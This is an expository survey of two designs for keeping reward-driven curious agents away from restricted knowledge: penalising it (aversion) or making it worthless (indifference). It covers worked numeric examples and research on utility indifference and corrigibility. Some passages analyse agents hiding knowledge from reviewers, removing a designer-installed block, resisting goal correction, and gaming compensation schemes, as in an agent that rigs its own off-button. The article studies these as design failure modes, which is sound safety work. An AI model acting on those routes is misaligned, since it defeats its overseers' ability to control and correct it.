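# Aversion versus indifference toward restricted knowledge in curious agents

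## Curious agents, restricted knowledge and the two designs

In artificial intelligence research, a curious agent is a program that earns reward for learning about its surroundings. The idea of reward comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, observes the result, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to maximize the total over time. The reward usually measures progress on a task, such as winning a game or escaping a maze. A curiosity reward is the reward an agent receives for learning, separate from any reward for completing a task.

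Curiosity rewards do not depend on subject matter. An agent earns as much for learning a fact about the chemistry of nerve agents as for learning one about the chemistry of soap, if it was equally unsure of both. Designers may well want the agent to leave one body of knowledge alone, called the restricted knowledge, and the two broad ways to do this are aversion and indifference. Under aversion, each bit of restricted knowledge the agent acquires reduces its reward. Under indifference, acquiring restricted knowledge neither raises nor lowers what the agent is trying to maximize.

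Aversion and indifference sound nearly alike, and in easy cases they produce the same behavior. Choosing between them is harder than it looks, partly because nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing them directly. The evidence comes from related work on penalties for side effects, methods for making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown, decision theory, and machine unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model).

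### Why designers reward learning

Task reward is often scarce. A program in a large maze may take thousands of steps before it reaches the one square that gives a reward, and until then it cannot tell good steps from bad ones. The crude remedy is to have the program act at random some of the time. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, observed that most of the leading systems of the day still explored this way. They described a reward for knowledge as a principled and general way to make a program explore when task rewards are few.

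Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who worked out much of the theory, gave two more reasons in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. The first is that an ordinary reinforcement learner must choose between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, while an agent whose goal is to learn avoids this dilemma because exploring already serves its goal. The second is that an agent that controls its own inputs can cheat by giving itself reward, but it can't learn anything from inputs it chose, since it already knows what they are. Ring and Orseau had made this point with the delusion box, a device through which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports their conclusion that a knowledge-seeking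 agent will not consistently use it.

### Putting a number on learning

To reward learning, a designer needs a measure of it. The usual one supposes that the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world, and it compares those probabilities after an observation with the probabilities before. If $p(h)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h$ before the observation and $p'(h)$ the probability after it, the information gain is

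$$IG = D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_h p'(h)\,\log_2 \frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents this divergence as a principled way to quantify what an agent learns in one time step, and *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) interprets it as the number of bits the agent has gathered about its environment.

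Suppose a laboratory robot has an unlabeled vial that holds either compound A or compound B, and it gives each a probability of one half. After a test, its probability for A rises to 0.9. The information gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.763 − 0.232, or about 0.53 bits. A test that identified the compound with certainty would have yielded 1 bit.

In the reverse case, the robot starts out 90% sure of A, and a surprising test brings it back to even odds. The formula gives about 0.74 bits, although the robot is now less certain than before. This is correct because the formula measures how far the robot's beliefs moved, and they moved a long way. Some of the literature uses a slightly different definition. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis with working demonstrations of these agents, defines the gain as the drop in entropy, or the agent's overall uncertainty.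 On that definition, the surprising test yields minus 0.53 bits.

The two definitions agree when an agent averages over the observations it expects, so an agent planning ahead acts the same way under either. They disagree about single observations after the fact. This matters to a designer who wants to penalize restricted knowledge, because under the entropy definition, a result that undermined a confident belief about a forbidden subject would increase the agent's reward.

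### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, made the reward for learning the agent's entire goal. He placed his agent halfway between two idealizations, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favors the simple ones. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent agent, adds actions and rewards to that method. Like AIXI, Orseau's agent takes actions, but it needs no teacher or external rewards. It aims to explore its world as well as any agent could.

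The 2011 version scored an observation by how improbable it was, which Orseau admits in the interview was a flaw. This scoring fails in a world with any randomness. Every frame of static on a detuned television is extremely improbable, so the agent would watch static forever, even though it learns nothing from it. Seeing one random frame instead of another doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis about the world, so the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after is zero.

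In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) redesigned the agent to seek information gain and showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead into traps it cannot escape. When Aslanides ran both kinds of agent in a simulated grid with a source of noise, the agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the noise source and stopped exploring, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally.

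Another result of the 2013 paper bears more directly on restricted knowledge. The agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This ability is useful in science, but it means that forbidding a few experiments may not keep an agent ignorant of a subject, since the agent may work out how a dangerous experiment would end without running it.

Aslanides and colleagues stress that these agents are meant as models of rational behavior, not as efficient algorithms. The measure is also less neutral than it looks, because the amount an agent learns from an observation depends on which hypotheses it started with and how probable it took each to be. Two agents can therefore see the same thing and gain different numbers of bits.

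A useful agent also needs to do a job, and researchers have proposed several ways of combining this with curiosity. BayesExp, which Aslanides and colleagues describe, pursues ordinary reward until the expected information gain passes a threshold, then explores for a while before returning to ordinary reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* presents an agent called Inq, which starts exploring with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, so its exploration dies out as the expected gain does. Both agents stop exploring a subject when they expect no information from it that would count toward this gain, which hints at how indifference might work in practice.

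### A curiosity reward at work

AutoDiscovery, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, is the best example of a working curious agent. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the result to propose the next one.

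Bayesian surprise, also called information gain, guides the search. It is the KL divergence between the model's belief in a hypothesis after the experiment and its belief before. Because a language model has no explicit table of probabilities for its beliefs, the researchers put the hypothesis to it many times and count how often it answers "true", first without the experimental result and then with it.

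Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before seeing the result and once out of ten after. The method turns the first count into a distribution of belief centered on 0.75. Adding the second count moves the center to about 0.45. Because the belief has crossed 0.5, the system registers a surprise. A shift from 0.95 to 0.75 would not qualify, however much information it carried.

A tree search then selects where to look next. Each hypothesis is a node, and new hypotheses branch off from old ones. The search favors branches that have produced surprises, with a bonus for branches it has rarely explored.

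To find out whether the reward itself was doing any good, Agarwal and colleagues swapped it for three simpler ones. In each, the language model just answered a direct question: is this hypothesis surprising, is it interesting, is it useful? People with graduate training in science or engineering then rated the hypotheses that each search had produced. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out like this:

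| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's direct answer: surprising? | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's direct answer: interesting? | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's direct answer: useful? | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is striking. Measuring how a model's beliefs move finds results that surprise people far more often than asking the model what is surprising. The other two columns are flat. Agarwal and colleagues take the flatness as a sign that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to rate. Perhaps so, but the same numbers fit a plainer reading, on which surprise and value are different things and the reward tracks only surprise. (The paper's headline figure, 5 to 29% more discoveries, belongs to a separate test, in which the researchers held the reward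 fixed and compared ways of searching.)

AutoDiscovery worked with 21 datasets on harmless subjects such as freshwater fish, mortgages and school performance. But its reward has no term for subject matter, so it would score hypotheses from a dataset on pathogens the same way.

### Are language-model agents curious at all?

Most AI agents in use are language models with access to tools, and they typically have no curiosity reward of this kind. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that such agents explore by chance, drawing varied outputs from a fixed model, rather than out of curiosity. To be curious by the paper's definition, an agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions based on where it expects to improve, and keep the improvement after the immediate context is gone. For open-ended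 research, it must also choose its own questions. AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting this last condition, although people still choose its datasets.

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss the fair objection that a language model's predictions improve as evidence accumulates in its context, which looks much like learning. They answer that the improvement does not guide what the model does next and disappears with the context.

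Experiments partly support this. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions inside agents' tasks and recorded how often the agents found them and how often they then opened or ran them. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital chores, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation in 97.5% of runs for a command that returns the full solution, but used the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the three models in the study found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37 to 50%.

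How often agents used the planted solution depended on the setup. A larger reasoning budget raised gpt-oss-120b's rate on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. Training on a narrow range of tasks lowered the rate for another model. An extra editing tool also lowered it but raised the agents' success on the task, so curiosity in this sense does not always increase with competence.

These models were from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently. An agent may also leave the answer key unopened either because it lacks curiosity or because its training taught it not to cheat, and the rate of use does not distinguish the two. Engländer and colleagues tried other file names and formats, which helps check whether the results depend on labeling but does not obviously separate these two explanations.

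It would also be hard to check whether a design for restricted knowledge had worked, because an agent with no curiosity, an indifferent agent and an averse agent can all leave the same file unopened. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioral test that could be adapted here. The tester offers an agent several actions of similar value for its task, sees whether it prefers the informative one, then switches off the curiosity signal and sees whether the preference disappears. An indifferent agent should show no such preference for restricted information even with the signal on.

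### Why some knowledge might be off limits

Science is based on the presumption that knowing more is better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shares this presumption but thinks the exceptions are worth cataloguing. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information can also cause harm, but it falls outside this definition.

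Some of Bostrom's categories fit research agents closely. A data hazard is specific information that could cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that could cause harm even without the details. The idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction may be all that a capable team needs, and a demonstration that such a bomb can work helps them further. Pointing at something already public can create an attention hazard, because an adversary with many options gains a lot from learning which few are promising. Bostrom also lists less dangerous cases, in which people deliberately maintain ignorance to keep juries impartial, keep reviewers anonymous and measure the placebo effect. For a research agent analyzing a blinded drug trial, the restricted knowledge is which patients took the drug.

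The definition concerns the spread of information, while both designs affect whether the agent acquires it. This is easy to defend, because an agent cannot leak or misuse information it never learned, but the agent may also miss information that would have done no harm in its hands. The danger of information is also not proportional to the number of bits. Learning whether a certain weapon is feasible provides at most one bit to someone who began at even odds, yet that bit may be more useful to an adversary than a thousand bits of detail.

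### Three experiments, three ways of scoring them

A small example with invented numbers makes the designs easier to compare. An agent has to pick one of three experiments.

- **Safe** yields 3 bits of permitted knowledge.
- **Near** yields 6 bits of permitted knowledge and carries a 10% chance of revealing 8 bits of restricted knowledge as well.
- **Direct** yields 1 bit of permitted knowledge and 8 bits of restricted knowledge, for certain.

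Every permitted bit scores 1. The designs differ only over a restricted bit. Under plain curiosity it scores 1 like any other, under indifference it scores 0, and under aversion it scores minus λ, where λ (the penalty rate) is the reward that the agent loses for each restricted bit. Near reveals 0.8 restricted bits on average, which is 10% of 8, and the expected scores follow:

| Experiment | Plain curiosity | Indifference | Aversion |
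|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Near | 6.8 | 6 | 6 − 0.8λ |
| Direct | 9 | 1 | 1 − 8λ |

The plainly curious agent picks Direct and goes straight for the restricted knowledge because most of the bits are there, though it has no special preference for it. The indifferent agent picks Near, as does an averse agent with a penalty rate of 1, which scores Near at 5.2 and Direct at −7.

In the table, the two designs differ only in the value of λ. Setting λ to 0 turns the averse column into the indifferent one, and setting it to −1 gives plain curiosity. But the table covers only what a bit is worth in itself. Restricted knowledge can also have instrumental value, when it would help the agent with permitted research later on. Full indifference requires removing that value too, which setting λ to 0 does not do.

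The designs differ on four questions, all of which arise in the example. One concerns self-blinding, which means refusing, blocking or erasing information to avoid a penalty for having it. Suppose an averse agent has chosen Near and is waiting for the result. It will lose 8λ if the result is the restricted one. It could read the result and accept any penalty, but it might also be able to decline to read it, block the instrument or erase the record afterward. Orseau's argument that an agent cannot fake knowledge was about gaining knowledge. It is unclear whether the argument also applies to an agent that has a reason to lack knowledge, or to appear to lack it.

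The example assumes the figure of 8, but a real system needs a procedure to measure how much restricted knowledge the agent has acquired, because the penalty for learning is based on that measure. Can designers build one that stays accurate when the agent's reward depends on it?

Near also appears to be the best of the three experiments for legitimate science, since its permitted yield is twice that of Safe and its risk is modest. How large can the penalty grow before it stops the agent from doing the research it was built to do?

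One time in ten, Near gives an agent seeking permitted knowledge 8 bits of restricted knowledge, which is an accidental discovery. Unlike the indifferent agent, the averse agent has a reason to wish this had not happened. What does each agent do next, with the restricted result already in its memory and more experiments to choose?

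## The case for penalizing restricted knowledge

The main argument for aversion is that it leaves a safety margin. The scores for Safe, Near and Direct assumed that a restricted bit has no value to the agent except through curiosity, and that assumption can easily fail. Designers may specify the task reward badly. If they reward an agent for every toxic compound it flags, they also reward it for learning about poisons. The restricted knowledge may also have instrumental value. In both cases the agent still has a reason to acquire restricted knowledge after its curiosity reward drops to zero.

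### The margin, step by step

Let v be this extra value, counted in permitted bits per restricted bit. An averse agent then scores each restricted bit at v − λ. With the same yields as before, the two experiments that can reveal restricted knowledge score

$$\text{Direct} = 1 + 8(v-\lambda), \qquad \text{Near} = 6 + 0.8(v-\lambda)$$

The agent chooses Direct when its score is the larger of the two. Subtracting 1 and 0.8(v − λ) from both sides of that inequality leaves

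$$7.2(v-\lambda) > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad v-\lambda > \frac{5}{7.2} \approx 0.69$$

An agent that chooses Direct over Near gives up 5 permitted bits and expects 7.2 extra restricted bits in exchange. With no penalty, it switches to Direct once v passes about 0.69. A penalty rate of λ raises that threshold by exactly λ, so a rate of 1 lets the designers underestimate v by 1 more before the agent's choice changes.

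Suppose the 8 restricted bits would unlock 6 further permitted bits in later experiments. Then v is 6/8, or 0.75, which is just past the tipping point. The scores at three penalty rates are:

| Experiment | λ = 0 | λ = 0.06 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Near | 6.6 | 6.55 | 5.8 |
| Direct | 7 | 6.52 | −1 |

An agent that scores restricted bits at zero chooses Direct, which scores 7 to Near's 6.6. A penalty rate of 0.06 is just enough to prevent this, and at a rate of 1 Direct scores far below Near. The agent stays on Near at any rate from 0.06 to 4.5 and switches to Safe above 4.5, so designers who know v roughly can still get the choice they want.

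The agent in the first column is not fully indifferent, because its v is still 0.75. With v at zero, it would choose Near. The case for aversion is that designers cannot be sure they have removed every source of v. If they miss one worth more than 0.69 per restricted bit, an agent with no penalty chooses Direct.

### An AI that does not want to know

Some writers on AI safety have considered how to keep an AI ignorant of a whole subject, though not in terms of a penalty rate. The best-known proposal is the behaviorist genie of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines the behaviorist kind as an AI averted from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It is named after the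 behaviorist psychologists, who considered it disreputable to theorize about what went on inside people's heads.

An AI like this would be worse at manipulating its programmers and less likely to model a person in such detail that the model could itself suffer. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. But Arbital calls the restriction very severe because it rules out several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value.

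*Thoughts on Human Models* gives another reason for keeping an AI ignorant of people. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people check the design. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it has a detailed model of its reviewers, it may have found a design that merely looks good. The review is a useful check because the AI did not use the reviewers' judgment to produce the design. The same reasoning applies to scientific agents. An agent's analysis of a blinded drug trial is more convincing if the agent could not have fitted the results to the list of who took the drug.

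Yudkowsky (2015) named the general idea in *Epistemic exclusion*. He defined it as a hypothetical limitation that makes an AI "not model (and if reflectively stable, not want to model)" some part of physical or mathematical reality, or model it only in a restricted way that gives up some predictive accuracy. A property is reflectively stable if an agent would keep it when able to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky added that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. He expected naive attempts to fail because most facts are connected to many others, and he gave the example of an AI that must know everything except what is in one basement. He also allowed that an exclusion could be good enough in practice without being total.

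Not wanting restricted knowledge is a weaker condition than wanting to avoid it, so an indifferent agent could satisfy this definition as well as an averse one could.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the behaviorist genie was not worth working on while more urgent problems remained. He made two objections in a comment on the Arbital entry. First, he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. Second, if an AI stays under control only while it doesn't think about people, something must be deeply wrong with it, and that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

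The first objection is much weaker when the restricted knowledge is narrow. Avoiding the genome of one pathogen restricts an agent far less than avoiding all knowledge of minds. The second objection is a good one when v comes from a broken task reward, because designers should repair that reward rather than offset it with a penalty. But it does not apply to the worked case above, where the agent chooses Direct because the restricted bits lead to more of the permitted science that its designers built it to produce.

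### Why wanting matters

If designers blocked an agent's access to restricted knowledge but left it wanting that knowledge, the agent would look for a way around the block, and the designers would be relying on it not to find one. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* advises against running any search that the designers hope will fail, because the search may cover strategies they never imagined. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* makes the same point with an AI that suddenly gets an Internet connection. The AI will use the connection if only an air gap was keeping it offline, but will do nothing with it if it wasn't thinking about the Internet to begin with.

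This is a reason to change what the agent wants, but it doesn't favor aversion over indifference. One argument for aversion applies to agents that rewrite their own code. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that an AI indifferent to a safety measure in its code would tend to leave that code out of its next version, so it needs some positive motivation to keep the measure. He was writing about safety measures in general, such as off-switches, not about knowledge.

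The argument carries over only partly, because an agent can be indifferent to restricted knowledge without being indifferent to the code that makes it so. Suppose an indifferent agent, with v at zero, considers replacing itself with a plainly curious successor that would choose Direct. The current agent scores Direct at 1 and Near at 6, so it would lose 5 by the replacement. An averse agent with a penalty rate of 1 scores Direct at −7 and Near at 5.2, so it would lose 12.2. Both agents have a reason to keep their code, and the averse agent's reason is stronger.

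If Direct instead yields 6 permitted bits, the same as Near, the indifferent agent loses nothing by the replacement and may well drop the code, as Yudkowsky predicted, while the averse agent still loses 7.2.

A penalty outweighs the agent's reasons for wanting restricted knowledge but does not remove them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the likely result of penalties in general. If a penalty rules out the agent's favorite option, the agent may choose the most similar option that doesn't trigger the penalty. In the worked case, an agent that gained the 6 unlocked bits without the knowledge measure registering the 8 restricted ones would score 7 at any penalty rate. The margin protects against underestimating v but not against a gap in the measure.

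### The argument from suspicion

Another objection to any built-in barrier to thought is that an AI may notice the barrier, wonder who put it there, and remove it as a precaution. The post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* illustrates this with a story.

In the story, designers build an AI for one limited task and block it from thinking about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. They worry that such a mind could influence the AI without sending a signal, if the AI worked out what that mind would want and acted on it. The AI then reads Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an adversary whose slow replies suggest he is not on Earth. It realizes that it cannot verify for certain who created it. It also notices that its thinking stalls whenever it tries to consider how distant superintelligences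 relate to its values.

In the story, the AI's designers installed the block to protect it, and the AI recognizes this possibility. But a superintelligence that had already compromised the AI would want the same block in place. The AI considers itself morally obliged to find out which explanation is true, so it removes the block. Telling the AI about the block in advance might not help, since an attacker could tell it the same thing.

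The author admits that this is one scenario and that some objections to generalizing from it are valid, but the central idea doesn't depend on superintelligences. If an agent analyzing a drug trial finds that it cannot think about one column of the data, it has reason to suspect a bug or a break-in, and a careful agent would investigate.

The AI in the story notices the block because it tries to think about something and can't. An agent whose own preference is to avoid that subject ordinarily has no reason to try, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply. It might still inspect its own objective, find the penalty there and wonder where it came from.

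There is some reason to think that an agent able to rewrite its own goals would leave the penalty alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that what it calls a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Such an agent predicts how a rewrite would change its later behavior and judges the result by its current goals. Deleting the penalty would lead it to acquire restricted knowledge later, which it now counts as a loss. By this reasoning, the agent would keep the penalty whatever its origin, even if an attacker had planted it.

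Everitt and colleagues also analyzed two less reliable kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future by the goals it will have at that time. It does best by adopting a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly, which removes the penalty along with its other goals. An ignorant agent does not foresee that rewriting itself will affect its behavior, so it may delete the penalty by accident. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic design with reinforcement learning. This is a problem for aversion, because the obvious way to build an averse agent is to subtract λ from a reward signal.

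These proofs are about goals in general, not knowledge, and they assume an agent that knows exactly what each rewrite will do. A realistic agent also resists its designers' attempts to change its goals, so if they restrict the wrong subject by mistake, it will resist the correction.

The agent must also care about the penalty for its own sake. If it avoids restricted knowledge only because it believes its designers want it to, then any doubt about who its designers are also gives it reason to doubt the penalty.

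An averse agent can leave its penalty unchanged and still choose to incur it. The value of finding out whether someone has tampered with it adds to v. If the answer is valuable enough, v − λ passes the tipping point and the agent seeks the answer despite its aversion. Holding the aversion as a preference therefore protects it from removal, but whether it stops the agent from looking still depends on the size of λ.

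### Setting λ when v is unknown

The right penalty rate depends on v, which varies from task to task and which designers usually don't know. When v is 0, the agent stays on Near at any rate below 3.75. When v is 5, the rate must be above 4.3 to keep the agent away from Direct, so no single rate gives the right choice in both cases. A rate above 4.3 makes the agent fall back to Safe when v is 0, which halves its permitted yield.

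A small fact can also have a large v. Suppose one restricted bit, such as whether a certain reaction works, would unlock 20 permitted bits. Then v is 20, and a penalty of 1 or even 4 for that bit makes little difference.

Machine learning researchers have the same trouble with penalties of every kind. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong tool for a requirement that must be met. A penalty coefficient sets the tradeoff between the requirement and the system's other objectives, but it doesn't directly set the level of compliance, so finding a coefficient that gives an acceptable level takes trial and error. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven full training runs to get close to that target.

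Choosing λ by trial and error is worse with restricted knowledge, because designers discover that λ was too low only after the agent has acquired the knowledge. They could practice on a harmless subject, but they would learn the right λ for that subject's v, which may be quite different from the restricted subject's v.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend setting a limit directly. In the running example, a limit of one expected restricted bit per experiment rules out Direct, at 8 bits, and allows Near, at 0.8, regardless of v. A system can be trained to stay within a limit by using a penalty rate that adjusts itself, rising while the system is over the limit and falling while it is under. On a small classification task with a target of 70%, none of the fixed coefficients they tried hit the target, but the self-adjusting version hit it across a wide range of settings.

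This helps during training, but the resulting rate is only high enough for the training tasks. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may stay within a limit on its training data and break it on new data, which could happen here if a new task has a higher v.

Another common method penalizes the square of the excess over a limit. If each restricted bit over the limit is worth v to the agent, and the penalty for an excess of x bits is βx², the agent does best at x = v/(2β). It therefore always exceeds the limit, and doubling v doubles the excess. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states more generally that smooth penalties like this one typically match a strict limit only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients can make training noisier and agents overly conservative.

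The work closest to curious agents, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026), is more encouraging. It rewarded agents for spreading their visits widely over situations and actions, with a squared penalty for exceeding a limit. It proved that training ends close to the best exploration the limit allows, with only a small violation. The theory also shows how to choose the penalty coefficient, and results in a grid world did not depend on tuning it finely. But the limit applies to where the agents go, not to what they learn. The guarantee also assumes that the designers have specified the whole objective, but v is the part they left out.

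## The case for indifference to restricted knowledge

Designers who don't know v can also try to make it irrelevant. If nothing an agent gains from restricted knowledge counts toward its score, they don't have to estimate how useful that knowledge would be or find a penalty large enough to outweigh it. The agent also has no reason to look for restricted knowledge, resist barriers to it, or hide what it has learned.

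Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, illustrated the idea in *Utility indifference* (2010) by imagining an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who will blow it up at the first hint of defection. An intelligent AI that meant to defect would start by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The explosives would then still work when the guard needed them.

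The same reasoning applies to a filter that withholds restricted results from a research agent. An indifferent agent gains nothing by bypassing the filter, so it will leave the filter alone if bypassing it takes even a little time or effort.

### Weak and full indifference

A weakly indifferent agent assigns zero value to each restricted bit in itself but can still value it as a means to other goals, while a fully indifferent agent doesn't value it in either way.

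The agent with a penalty rate of zero was weakly indifferent. It chose Direct because the 8 restricted bits would unlock 6 permitted ones. A fully indifferent agent ignores the unlocked bits, scores Near at 6 and Direct at 1, and chooses Near. It would still choose Near if v were 20, whereas an averse agent would then need a penalty rate above 19.3 to avoid Direct.

Weak indifference can also leave an agent with a reason to hide what it knows. Suppose reviewers stop a project whenever they find that the agent has acquired restricted knowledge. The agent loses nothing by acquiring the restricted bits, but it loses permitted bits if the project is stopped, so it does better if the reviewers never find out. The claim that an indifferent agent has nothing to hide therefore applies only to full indifference.

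Weak indifference is easier to build than full indifference. Designers with a working measure of knowledge can leave restricted bits out of the curiosity reward, which is enough when v is below 0.69. Full indifference is harder because the value of restricted knowledge arrives later, as permitted bits, and nothing marks those bits as having come from a restricted source.

### Paying the difference

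Armstrong made the AI indifferent to the explosives by correcting its values using its own estimates. The more obvious method is to set the value of destruction equal to the value of defection, but this requires designers to know what defection is worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they would just set that value to zero.

Take an event X that may or may not happen, and consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that point. Let U(E₁) be the average utility of those in which X then happens, and U(E₀) the average utility of those in which it doesn't. In every world where X happens, the correction replaces the original utility u with

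$$u' = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The average utility is then U(E₀) either way, so before X the agent has no reason to care which outcome occurs.

Let X be the discovery of restricted knowledge during Near. If the agent makes the discovery, it expects 6 permitted bits plus the 6 that the discovery unlocks, so U(E₁) is 12. If it doesn't, it expects only the 6 permitted bits. The correction subtracts 6 from the first case, so Near scores 6 either way. If the discovery unlocked 20 bits, the correction would subtract 20. The agent calculates this figure, so the designers don't need to know it.

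The method fails for Direct, which always reveals the restricted knowledge. There are no worlds in which the agent runs Direct and makes no discovery, so U(E₀) is an average over an empty set. Armstrong warned that the calculation could divide zero by zero if the AI worked out in advance that one outcome was impossible, and he recommended using events whose probability stays fixed, such as quantum measurements. The probability of a discovery, however, depends on which experiment the agent chooses.

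An agent that can trigger the event itself may also exploit the correction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent with an off-button and a correction that compensates it for being switched off. Before gambling, the agent builds a small arm that will press the button if the agent loses. The correction depends on what the agent could have expected if the button had stayed unpressed, which now happens only when the agent wins. The correction therefore compensates the agent as if it had won, even when it loses. In the simulation, an agent with one such correction always gambled, even at unfavorable odds.

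A research agent could do something similar. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of yielding 10 permitted bits and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 1 bit on average. If the agent plans to look up a restricted fact whenever the experiment fails, "no discovery" occurs only when the experiment succeeds. A correction calculated from before the experiment therefore raises the value of every failure to 10 bits. The plan scores 10, well above Near, so the correction gives the agent a motive to seek restricted knowledge even though it was supposed to remove that motive.

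*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version of indifference that calculates the compensating reward only once the AI reaches the point where someone can switch it off. The AI may still avoid that point, so the paper suggests basing the reward on what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

### Events an agent cannot influence

Armstrong's (2017) *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* describes a family of related methods and the conditions each one needs. One aim is an event-dependent reward, in which the agent pursues one reward function if an event happens and another if it doesn't. The risk is that the agent will prefer one of the two and try to bring about the event that leads to it.

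The danger disappears if the event is unbiasable, meaning that its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A coin toss that nobody can rig is unbiasable because the agent can't make heads more likely, even if it looks at the coin early.

Effective disbelief is a way to make an agent behave as if some event would never happen. Armstrong explained it with a bettor who always bets on tails, at any odds. The bettor might be certain that heads is impossible, or might simply have nothing at stake when the coin lands heads. The bets look the same either way. To imitate disbelief, designers can therefore remove the stakes:

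$$R' = (1-I)R + cI$$

Here R is the original reward, I is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and c is a constant. When the event happens, the agent gets c no matter what it did. If the event is unbiasable, the value of c doesn't affect which policy is best, because the agent has the same chance of receiving c under every policy.

This looks like a good fit for restricted knowledge. An agent that acted as if it would never make the discovery wouldn't plan around having it, so the unlocked bits would not tempt it. But the agent chooses whether to discover. The chance of a discovery is zero under Safe, 10% under Near and 100% under Direct, so the event is biasable and c affects the choice:

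| Experiment | Score | c = 0 | c = 6 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Near | 5.4 + 0.1c | 5.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Direct | c | 0 | 6 | 10 |

With c at zero, Near scores 5.4 and Direct scores 0. This is effectively aversion, because an agent that makes a discovery loses all the permitted bits from the same experiment. Oddly, the rule applies a higher penalty rate to the experiment that produces more legitimate science. With v at zero, the loss corresponds to a rate of 0.75 under Near but only 0.125 under Direct.

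At c = 10, the agent seeks the discovery. At c = 6, Near has the score it would have under full indifference, but the reward for discovery is large enough that Direct ties with Near. Setting c to 1 would correct Direct's score but make Near's wrong. No constant gives both experiments the right score, because what the agent would have earned without the discovery depends on the experiment.

### What would have happened anyway

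Armstrong's policy counterfactual replaces a biasable event with an unbiasable one. Designers choose a default policy, and the new event, Y, is that the original event would have happened if the agent had followed that policy from the start. To estimate the probability of Y, the agent uses everything it has observed to work out how the world probably began. It then calculates how often the default policy would have led to the original event from each possible beginning and averages the results. Y is unbiasable because the agent can learn about the beginning through its actions but cannot change how the world began.

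Suppose Near will reveal restricted knowledge only if the sample has a certain property, and one sample in ten has it. If the default policy is to run Near, Y has a 10% probability whichever experiment the agent actually runs. If we ignore the unlocked bits for now, Safe scores 2.7 + 0.1c, Near scores 5.4 + 0.1c and Direct scores 0.9 + 0.1c. The 0.1c term is the same for all three, so c no longer gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid the discovery.

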